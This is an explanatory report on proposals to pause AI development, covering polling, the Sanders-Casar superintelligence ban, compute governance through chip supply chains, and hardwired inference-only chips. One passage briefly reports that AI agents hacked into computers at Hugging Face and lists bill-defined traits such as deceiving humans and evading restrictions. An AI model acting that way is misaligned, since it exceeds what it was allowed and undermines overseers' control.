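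The sponsor alone is a poor guide to a poll's result, however. The lowest figure on speed, the half that Gold reports, comes from a poll commissioned for a new organization that Alex Bores launched. Bores ran for Congress in New York and lost after the AI industry made him one of its main targets, so his organization had good reason to want a high number. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from a think tank that favors regulation, found that voters who had to choose among policies for advanced AI picked mandatory safety and security standards every time that option was available. They also wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. This is a strong demand, but a company could meet part of it by showing that it has a working off switch, and keep building.

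Later reports of a poll can also change its meaning. In the Fox News survey, 8 in 10 voters chose a "careful approach". Balara reported the result under a headline in which voters "say go slow". Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, then listed it in a memo under the heading "Americans Are Demanding Stronger AI Regulation", though the memo repeats the original wording below the heading. Each change is small, but a careful approach need not be slow, and a company can go slow without regulation. Another change this small would misrepresent the same voters as supporters of a pause.

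### How many want a pause in the strict sense?

The best single estimate is that about three in ten Americans want a pause. The stop option in the Quinnipiac University Poll is close to the definition of an AI pause, since it would halt work on powerful new systems and doesn't mention removing existing ones. Respondents could have chosen a slowdown instead, so choosing to stop is a much better sign of commitment than saying yes to a single proposal.

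It still differs from Krueger's proposal in two ways. A pause "until their safety can be evaluated" has an end, perhaps a near one if evaluation improves quickly, and some of the 30 percent would presumably not support an indefinite halt. Quinnipiac also asked only about companies in the United States, and a person who thinks an American halt would let China take the lead might support a halt if every country stopped. The 30 percent figure could therefore overstate or understate support for Krueger's proposal, and the published figures don't show which.

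A broader measure would count everyone who would accept a pause, including people who would prefer something else. That group could be a majority, as the Future of Life Institute found and as Krueger says of his own polls. This support matters politically because few laws are anybody's first choice, but it is easy to lose. If Congress debated a pause, opponents would offer a slowdown or safety standards, giving many people who had said yes to a pause the milder option that the pollster left out.

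Krueger's claim about all political stripes holds up best for general attitudes. In *Trump and AI*, 80 percent of Democrats, 77 percent of independents and 73 percent of Republicans put safety before innovation. The gap between the parties grows to 22 points in the AP-NORC poll on whether AI is developing too fast, although a majority of Republicans still say it is. If Republicans are less worried about AI and its speed, they are probably also less willing to stop it. Across the whole public, a little under half as many people chose to stop as said AI was developing too fast. If that ratio held within each party, around 36 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans would support stopping, but this is a rough guess.

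Krueger also writes that Congress has a duty to produce a pause because Americans favor one. If public support creates such a duty, the duty is stronger for independent safety standards, which 86 percent support even if development slows. The two demands could be similar in practice, since a standard that no company could meet would halt development just as a moratorium would. But most of the 86 percent did not choose to stop development when Quinnipiac offered that option.

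## Which pauses are on offer, and who supports or opposes them?

Krueger's proposal would stop AI development, and so would a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026. Several other proposals that people call a pause would not. Dario Amodei asks only for slower progress, and the AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July want governments to prepare for a possible slowdown.

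| Proposal | What would stop | Whom it would bind | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger's moratorium | All work on more capable AI | All countries | No set end |
| Sanders-Casar bill, temporary pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | Developers in the US | A fully staffed Department of Artificial Intelligence with rules in place |
| Sanders-Casar bill, ban | Superintelligence, and systems with any "precursor" trait | Everyone in the US | Nothing; the ban on superintelligence is permanent |
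| Casar's narrower ban | AI that designs and builds better AI | Developers in the US | "Better control on the situation" |
| Amodei's plan | Nothing; models improve more slowly | AI developers | No halt to end |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | No halt to end |

Krueger's moratorium is indefinite and would last until governments agreed to lift it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar pause with a stated end. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of human extinction from AI. The agreement would halt dangerous advances until development can go ahead without catastrophic risks. That condition would be hard to apply, because governments that disagree about the danger today would probably also disagree about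 whether it had passed.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders-Casar bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it outthinks humans in most fields or at most tasks, or if it could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so.

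The pause would cover "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in under 12 days, so any large developer could easily exceed it. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who violated the act could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". In their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the prison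 term to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

This way of ending the pause gives the president a lot of control over it. A president who disliked the law could nominate a cabinet secretary who would write lenient rules within months. If the president neglected the department instead, it would never be fully staffed and the pause would continue. Opponents of regulation would therefore have a good reason to set up the department quickly.

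The sponsors seem to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. Stan and Roll Call both describe the bill unveiled on 23 September as covering only systems that outperform humans. A model that merely equaled a competent office worker at most desk tasks would have been illegal under the first version but might be legal under the second. The later wording still doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or a leading expert.

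### Would the bill outlaw today's models?

In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen makes the most serious criticism of the bill's drafting. It concerns traits that the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill names six and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one, including systems that a company uses only internally.

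The first trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

On this wording, Schlangen is right about frontier models. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said in their press release that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". OpenAI's agents had shown the hacking ability at Hugging Face in July. The ability to deceive humans may be the broadest trait. Any good chatbot can write a convincing lie for a novelist, so a ban on the *capacity* to deceive would cover models that rarely deceive anyone.

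Two details support a milder reading of the bill. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign, which suggests monitoring rather than prison. In the 3 September summary, the new agency would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities" such as unauthorized cyberattacks, and the destruction only of superintelligence itself. If companies may repair a model that has a forbidden trait, the sponsors presumably don't mean to treat them as criminals for having such a model on the day the law takes effect.

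But Casar promoted the bill as a ban on systems with these traits, according to Roll Call. A ban on possession also does not obviously allow time for repairs, and a court would give the law's text more weight than a summary. Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true, since a spam filter has none of these traits, but it doesn't answer Schlangen's point about the most capable models.

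The bill as written would therefore probably outlaw the leading models of late 2026, though not AI in general. That goes further than Krueger, who would let people keep the chatbots they have. If the bill's ban on precursor traits is as permanent as its ban on superintelligence, its temporary pause would in effect never end for frontier developers. A company could apply for a charter once the department opened, but it still couldn't build a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and a new frontier model could hardly avoid doing that.

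Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until training is well under way, so an executive might have to defend in court the decision to start training. The sponsors could fix much of this by specifying a test and how well a system must perform on it before a trait counts. Exempting models already on the market would be simpler, but those include the models that alarmed the sponsors.

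### A narrower ban on AI that builds AI

Casar has since suggested a smaller bill. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. A day earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Casar then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the new Congress and might even win Republican votes.

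Recursive self-improvement still lacks a definition. When asked on the podcast how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders, but Reason notes that the bill uses the term once and doesn't define it. The precursor trait about automating research comes closest to a definition. Its main problem is that a model that is good at programming is also good at programming AI, and a skinny bill with the same wording would have the same problem.

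Congress could instead ban companies from using AI to design new models, without limiting what the models can do. Anthropic could then still sell a model that writes excellent code, but could not use it to design the next model. Customers would lose nothing they have now. The rule would be hard to enforce, though, because the forbidden work would look much like ordinary software engineering.

Even a strict ban would slow AI progress rather than pause it, because human researchers could carry on without AI's help. METR's estimate gives a rough idea of the size of the slowdown. If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for more than half of the extra speed, taking AI away would bring the rate down to between 1 and 1.5 times the old one. This assumes that Anthropic is typical and that its researchers would work as fast without AI tools as they did before they had them. That slowdown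 might satisfy voters who want AI to slow down, but it would not satisfy Krueger.

### Slowing down if others do

Amodei's plan of September 2026 would also let development continue, partly because he expects it to lead to medical cures. In February he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further in January, saying he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing.

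Neither promise requires any action until someone else acts. "Pacing the Frontier" calls for tools that would make a joint slowdown possible. A company head who would stop if rivals stopped needs a way to know that they have. The letter asks for the least of these proposals, and many of its signers don't want a pause. But Krueger's moratorium would need many of the same tools, so the letter could still help him.

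The sponsors of the ban don't think voluntary promises are enough. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes OpenAI's pledge to "halt further development", and Meta's to "stop development", if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. According to the announcement, none of these companies has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused part of its training for two weeks after the July break-in, although OpenAI itself decided when to end the pause. Casar told reporters that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

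### Who is for and against a halt

President Trump opposes restrictions, mainly because he sees AI as a race with China. In September he said, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," and the same week he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said he would start calling AI "superintelligence", because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", so a ban on superintelligence would, in his usage, be a ban on AI.

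Trump also has a more personal reason. He has said that he knows many of the people building AI and doesn't want to stop them from doing a great job, the Italian newspaper Il Foglio reports in *Hated big tech* (2026). It adds that many of them are his donors.

The heads of the leading AI companies want more regulation than Trump does. His resistance to government oversight has put him at odds with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). People in the industry who favor oversight argue that AI could cause a catastrophe. But a company can accept oversight and keep building AI, so Altman's disagreement with Trump doesn't mean he supports the pause Krueger wants.

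Musk comes closer, having joined the 2023 call for a pause of at least six months. In December 2025, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, he said he had "a lot of AI nightmares" and would slow the technology down if it were up to him. He runs xAI and could slow it down, but presumably he means that stopping one company would achieve little while its rivals continued. Amodei and Hassabis face the same difficulty.

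Some employees of these companies go further than their bosses. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, saying superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn’t be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support is informative because they know the work and may be worse off under a ban, but a few signatures are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

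Some people who want strict regulation oppose the bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, writes that a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary. In 2023 he also asked the Senate for an AI agency. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, rejects the bill's ban because it is permanent and binds only the United States. He wrote this on 3 September, before the sponsors narrowed their definition, but the change doesn't address either objection. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously and then asked for "a more measured approach". On 2 September he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

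### Should the United States stop alone?

The Sanders-Casar pause would bind only the United States at first, though the bill directs the government to seek agreements abroad and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. Many critics reject the pause because it would start with one country, and some of them fear superintelligence as much as Krueger does. The campaign group ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence everywhere, but its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls a domestic ban on data centers "unilateral disarmament". It argues that even stopping American companies from building superintelligence anywhere in the world would not be enough, because Chinese companies such as Alibaba openly pursue it.

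Supporters of a unilateral pause can answer by quoting Trump, who said in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If so, it could stop for a while without falling behind, and a bigger lead would allow a longer pause.

How long the United States could pause alone before China caught up depends on how fast Chinese developers would progress without new American models to copy. Suppose, for illustration, that the American lead is eight months. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, they would catch up after eight months. If half of their progress came from copying new American models, they would slow down and need about 16 months. If someone stole the best American model for them, they would catch up immediately.

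A short pause with a fixed end fits this reasoning well. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill fits it less well, because Congress would create a cabinet department, and hiring its staff and writing its rules could easily take more than eight months. An indefinite pause would eventually use up any lead, so it makes sense only if China stops too or if falling behind is acceptable.

Supporters therefore have to believe that an American halt would make a Chinese one more likely. It might do so by showing good faith and removing the rival that Chinese developers are racing against. It could also make a Chinese halt less likely, because China would have less reason to bargain for American restraint it already had. People who are confident about either effect are mostly guessing about decisions Xi has yet to make.

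Trump's side has to assume that China would keep going, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage, and that this country could control what it had built. Krueger denies the last assumption. If he is right, an American victory would be as dangerous as a Chinese one. But his fear alone doesn't justify a unilateral American pause, which would save nobody if a Chinese company built the same uncontrollable system two years later.

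Krueger's demand for an international moratorium is easier to defend on strategic grounds than the unilateral pause he says voters support, because a pause by both the US and China would avoid most of this dispute. In September, during the week of Xi's state visit to Washington, Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits that include a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked only for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in Britain also seeks to ban superintelligent AI, but British restraint would do little to settle the American worry about China.

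### What a bill would need to become law

No bill to pause AI had become law by early December 2026. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, gave the Sanders-Casar bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) presented the bill more as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for aggressive AI policy, whether or not it passes.

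Sanders also has an earlier bill that connects AI policy to the data centers voters opposed in November. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced on 25 March, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. In effect, companies that wanted to build would have to accept a safety law first. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee.

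The committee also received a bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that would require federal testing of the most powerful models. The Department of Energy would have to set up the program within 90 days, and companies that refused to comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. In the House, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has circulated a draft law on frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* includes definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents and "independent verification organizations". Both proposals are closer than a pause would be to the independent safety standards that most Americans told pollsters they want.

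All of them have little time left to pass, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. A new bill would normally go through committee, win a majority in the House and pass the Senate, where it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and move to a vote. Both chambers would have to approve the same text, and the president would have to sign it.

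Trump has given every sign that he would veto a pause. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, and they would have to include many Republicans. Some Republicans might consider it, since Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, both oppose data centers and attended the same AI conference in September. But opposing a data center is a much smaller step than voting to override Trump on a pause, and Casar's skinny bill looks more likely to attract Republicans than the ban he wrote with Sanders.

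Krueger's international moratorium depends on the president even more than a domestic pause does. Congress can instruct the government to seek an agreement, as the Sanders-Casar bill would, but it can't itself negotiate with Xi. If the agreement were a treaty, the president would have to submit it to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators present would have to approve it.

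## Why aim at chips rather than data centers?

Krueger aims at chips because a halt to chip production would stop the world's supply of compute, or computing power for AI, from growing. A ban on new data centers in the United States would mainly change where AI companies put their next chips. Neither measure would stop a company from training a new model on chips it already has.

### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

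*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case that Krueger builds on. The three technical inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a data set or an algorithm at almost no cost, and the owner still has the original. To keep an algorithm from spreading, a government has to control what people know and what they send each other. Compute, however, comes from chips, which are physical objects that can each be in only one place at a time.

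The paper gives four reasons why this makes compute a good target:

- Governments can detect it, because the clusters of chips that train large models use a lot of power. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.
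- Suppliers can withhold it. US export controls already limit the processing performance of chips sold to certain regions, as *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes.
- Inspectors can count it. Epoch AI adds up different chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power.
- Few companies make it, so a government has few factories to watch.

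The idea is older than the paper, which credits work by T. Hwang from 2018. Krueger takes it much further than the paper does. Its 19 authors, several of them then at OpenAI, disagreed about which controls on compute would be desirable, if any. They listed changing the overall pace of AI progress as one possible use, along with milder ones such as an international chip registry. They also warned that such controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and that better algorithms and hardware could make the controls less effective. They advised excluding small-scale computing from any controls.

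### Who makes an AI chip

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* divides the process into three main steps: design, fabrication and packaging. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates them by building the circuits on silicon wafers. For the most advanced chips, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and each costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

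The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce this memory. TSMC then packages the memory and the processor into a single unit. Nvidia's H100 has six memory stacks around its processor. Other companies build the finished chips into servers for data centers.

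| Step | Main companies | Government with direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication of the processor | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |

ASML seems an obvious place to intervene because it is the only supplier of EUV chipmaking machines. *AI Breakout Time*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, argues that strict oversight of a sole supplier can control the whole supply chain, partly because a $400 million sale is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one. The Dutch government already requires export permits for EUV machines, according to *Building the Pause Button* by the campaign group PauseAI. But blocking new sales would work slowly, since TSMC could keep making chips with the machines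 it has. PauseAI says the machines also have remote kill switches. Using them would be faster but far more drastic.

A quick halt would have to happen at a later step. An AI chip needs both memory and packaging to work, so Taiwan could stop most production alone, and South Korea and the United States could do so together by withholding memory. That is a lot to ask of Taiwan and South Korea. Their chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are the three most valuable companies in Asia, excluding state-owned firms, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

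Targeting packaging and memory would also affect few other products. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor fabrication. Closing TSMC's most advanced factories would therefore hit phones and laptops much harder than AI, while closing its advanced packaging lines would affect little besides AI chips.

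These governments have no authority over Chinese chipmakers, which are behind TSMC but could keep producing chips. If China refused to join, a halt would stop most, but not all, of the world's production of advanced AI chips.

### What a data center moratorium would leave untouched

A moratorium on new data centers would leave the chips already in use running. Most of those chips are in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

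An AI company can also get more compute without new construction by renting it. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch estimates in the same analysis that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, so there is plenty left to rent.

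Companies could also put better chips in the buildings they already have. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that the chips' total computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about a fifth more powerful than in the second quarter.

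A data center's power supply limits how much computing power it can gain from new chips, because newer chips often use more electricity. In both 2024 and 2025, OpenAI tripled its power capacity and quadrupled its computing power, so it got about a third more computing from each watt every year. This suggests that if OpenAI had to stay within its present buildings and power supply, upgrades at that pace would still add roughly a third to its computing power each year, which is far slower growth than quadrupling.

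The third gap is construction abroad. About 28 percent of new compute already goes to other countries, and American companies could build or rent more there. They would need sites, permits and a lot of electricity, so a national US moratorium would probably delay them.

One practical advantage of a data center moratorium is that the US can enact it alone, while Krueger's plan to halt chip production needs the cooperation of foreign governments. Voters in Janesville or Monterey Park can restrict a data center themselves, and Congress can restrict data centers nationwide.

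### How much difference a production halt would make

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Josh You estimates that the amount of computing power chipmakers sell each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, they sell about 26% more computing power each quarter than in the quarter before.

Call the latest quarter's sales 100. Sales in the three quarters before that were then about 79, 63 and 50, and so on back in time. If growth has been steady and nobody has retired any chips, all the compute ever sold is the sum of that series:

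100 × (1 + 1/1.26 + 1/1.26² + …) = 100 × 1.26 / 0.26 ≈ 485

The installed stock is therefore about 4.8 times the latest quarter's sales. Epoch AI's count of chips gives nearly the same ratio. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, up from about 16 million three months earlier, so the last quarter's sales were about 4 million, a fifth of the total.

Over the next four quarters, chipmakers would sell 126, 159, 200 and 252, for a total of 737. The stock would grow from 485 to 1,222, about 2.5 times as much. If production stopped, the stock would stay at 485.

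A US data center moratorium would leave the stock of chips somewhere between 691 and 1,222. The stock would rise by 206, to 691, if other countries kept buying their usual 28 percent of new chips and nobody bought the rest. It would reach 1,222, the same as without a moratorium, if buyers found room for all the other chips abroad or in existing buildings.

| Policy | Stock after one year | Growth |
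|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1,222 | 2.5 times |
| US data center moratorium | 691 to 1,222 | 1.4 to 2.5 times |
| Halt to chip production | 485 | none |

In practice, a production halt would take effect less abruptly, because companies need time to install the chips they buy. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Had production stopped then, the compute in use would still have grown by between a quarter and two thirds. Old chips would eventually wear out and shrink the stock, but not soon, because the stock has grown so fast that about 60 percent of it is less than a year old.

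The growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also from Epoch AI, estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, which is close to the 2.5-fold figure.

Timing matters for Krueger's plan because, at this rate of growth, governments that wait nine months to halt production will have about twice as much compute to deal with.

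### What a production halt would not stop

The chips already installed could train many more models. Epoch AI estimates that a company with 1 million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at once. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Frontier models now take much more compute than GPT-4 did, but companies could keep training them on existing chips.

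If a halt limited only the world's total compute, a leading developer could keep growing for a while by taking compute from others. OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If it raised its share from an eighth to a half, its compute would quadruple, which is as much as it usually gains in a year. It would have to outbid everyone else, and rental prices had already risen by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Even so, the halt could take a year or more to constrain the company that worries Krueger most, and smaller firms and universities would lose access first.

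Better algorithms would also keep raising AI capabilities. Sastry and colleagues point out that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about as much data and compute as earlier work used. Suppose new algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every year. After three years, the same chips could do work that would take eight times as many chips today. The halt would still help, because without it developers would have many more chips as well as the better algorithms.

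To turn a production halt into an AI pause, governments would also have to forbid training on existing chips and check for violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes inspections meant to confirm that monitored chips run existing models and don't train large new ones. Inspectors would also review training data for forbidden improvements. According to the paper, these inspections can't rule out progress on algorithms in secret data centers.

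It also raises a problem that inspectors would miss if they only checked whether chips were being used for training. A model good enough at research could help invent the next algorithm just by answering questions, which counts as inference. So inspectors would need to know what people are asking the model to do as well as what the chip is doing. Krueger's inference-only chips would have the same weakness if the approved models included one that can do AI research, as the leading models of late 2026 can.

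### From closing the factories to changing what they make

Krueger's plan also deals with existing chips, but his idea of what should happen to the industry changed during 2026. In April, as in 2025, he wanted to get rid of both the chips and the factories. Governments would compensate the companies and pay people to hand over unaccounted-for chips. They might also have to watch former chip engineers to make sure none started again in secret. He thought consumers would lose little apart from AI, since phones and laptops had barely improved in recent years.

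Krueger argued that if governments let AI spread, they would eventually have to choose between letting terrorists use it and spying on everybody to prevent that. Removing the hardware, he argued, would avoid both.

One reader asked whether Krueger meant to close TSMC altogether, since he seemed to expect people to keep buying new phones and laptops. Another compared the plan to cutting off the water supply to stop cholera, because medicine, finance and science depend on computing. This reader also argued that governments could only enforce the plan worldwide with the kind of surveillance Krueger wanted to avoid. A defender replied that it would be enough for now to stop building more compute, a milder plan than the one Krueger had described.

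In his November version, Krueger answers the question about TSMC by replacing the old chips with inference-only ones. The company could keep making phone processors and would still have an AI product to sell. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the companion website to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, also expects that governments could block new AI chip facilities with little effect on consumer hardware.

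The objection about science and medicine still partly holds. Researchers also use AI chips for work such as simulating the weather, which a chip that runs only approved AI models couldn't do, so researchers would need an exemption or different hardware. The worry about surveillance also remains, since governments would have to find the old chips before they could replace them.

Keeping the factories also makes the pause easier to reverse. TSMC would still have its machines and engineers, so a government that changed its mind could order chips for training again without rebuilding an industry. That should reassure people who fear a permanent ban, but it also means the indefinite pause Krueger wants would last only as long as the governments involved kept supporting it.

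## How would a chip that can only run approved models work?

Krueger's inference-only chips would need some way to restrict their owners to approved models. A designer could build an approved model into the chip's metal, fix only the architecture (the sequence of calculations a model performs) and let owners load the weights, or put a lock on an ordinary AI chip. The first design best fits the name "hardwired" and is the only one in which nobody can retrain the model on the chip. A start-up called Taalas has already built such a chip for a small model.

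### What training needs that inference doesn't

Inference takes an input x and the weights W and computes an output:

y = f(x; W)

Engineers call this a forward pass. W stays the same however often the chip repeats it. Training starts with a forward pass too, but then it measures how wrong the output was with a number L, called the loss. It works out how L would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers L:

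new W = W − η · ∂L/∂W

The derivative ∂L/∂W is the gradient, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

A model with a single weight computes y = w · x. If w is 2 and x is 3, the forward pass gives 6, and inference ends there. Training goes on to compare 6 with the right answer, 9. If the loss is the squared error, L = (6 − 9)² = 9 and the gradient is 2 · (6 − 9) · 3 = −18. With the learning rate η at 0.01, the weight rises from 2 to 2.18, and the model's next answer is 6.54, a little closer to 9.

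The final 3 in that gradient is the input. In a model with many layers, each layer's input is the output of the layer before it, so the chip must store these intermediate values until it needs them for the gradients. Working backwards through the layers takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training therefore takes around six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and inference about two. Training also needs more memory. A common method keeps about 16 bytes per weight, because it also stores the gradient and some running averages, while inference needs two or fewer. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 128 gigabytes for training and up to 16 for inference, not counting the intermediate values.

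A chip designed for inference can leave much of this out and save power. Google announced its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), built for inference, in 2016. It delivered 30 times the performance per watt of GPUs of the time, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). A year later, Google deployed TPU v2, a separate chip designed for training.

Most chips sold for inference would not be "inference-only" in Krueger's sense. Computing a gradient, like running a forward pass, is mostly matrix multiplication, so a chip that can multiply by any matrix its owner loads can do a good part of the work of training, though perhaps slowly and imprecisely. NVIDIA sells an inference accelerator, the Groq 3 LPX, which customers buy for speed and which works beside general-purpose racks that handle both training and inference. A pause needs chips that owners can't use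 for training even if they are willing to put up with great inconvenience.

### A model built into the metal

Taalas's HC1 chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. An ordinary AI chip fetches the weights from memory for each calculation, but the HC1 has them built into its circuit. Electronics For You describes the technique, mask ROM, as encoding the weights during fabrication. (ROM is read-only memory, and a mask is the stencil that prints one layer of a chip.) The HC1 can't retrain the model because that would require changing the weights, which are fixed in the chip's wiring.

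Ljubisa Bajic, Taalas' co-founder and chief executive, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 generates 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, nearly ten times as many as the best rival, at a tenth of the power. Taalas ran those tests itself, but heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* confirms the high speed, reporting almost 16,000 tokens a second in its own trial of the public demonstration, against about 230 for Nvidia's H200 on the same model. The quality of the answers is less certain, because Taalas compressed the model's weights to three and six bits each, which Bajic concedes made them somewhat worse.

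Each card draws about 200 watts. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and multiply by it. Taalas keeps the details secret.

*AI baked into silicon* explains that Taalas changes only two of a chip's roughly 100 metal layers to make it for another model. The company says it needs two months to turn a model's weights into working cards.

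A hardwired chip goes out of date with its model, which is normally a serious commercial weakness. Llama 3.1 was already about a year and a half old when Taalas unveiled the HC1 in February 2026. An AI pause would remove most of that problem, because a chip that can only run the current model loses little value if nobody may develop a better one. Its speed and low power use would then be good reasons to buy it.

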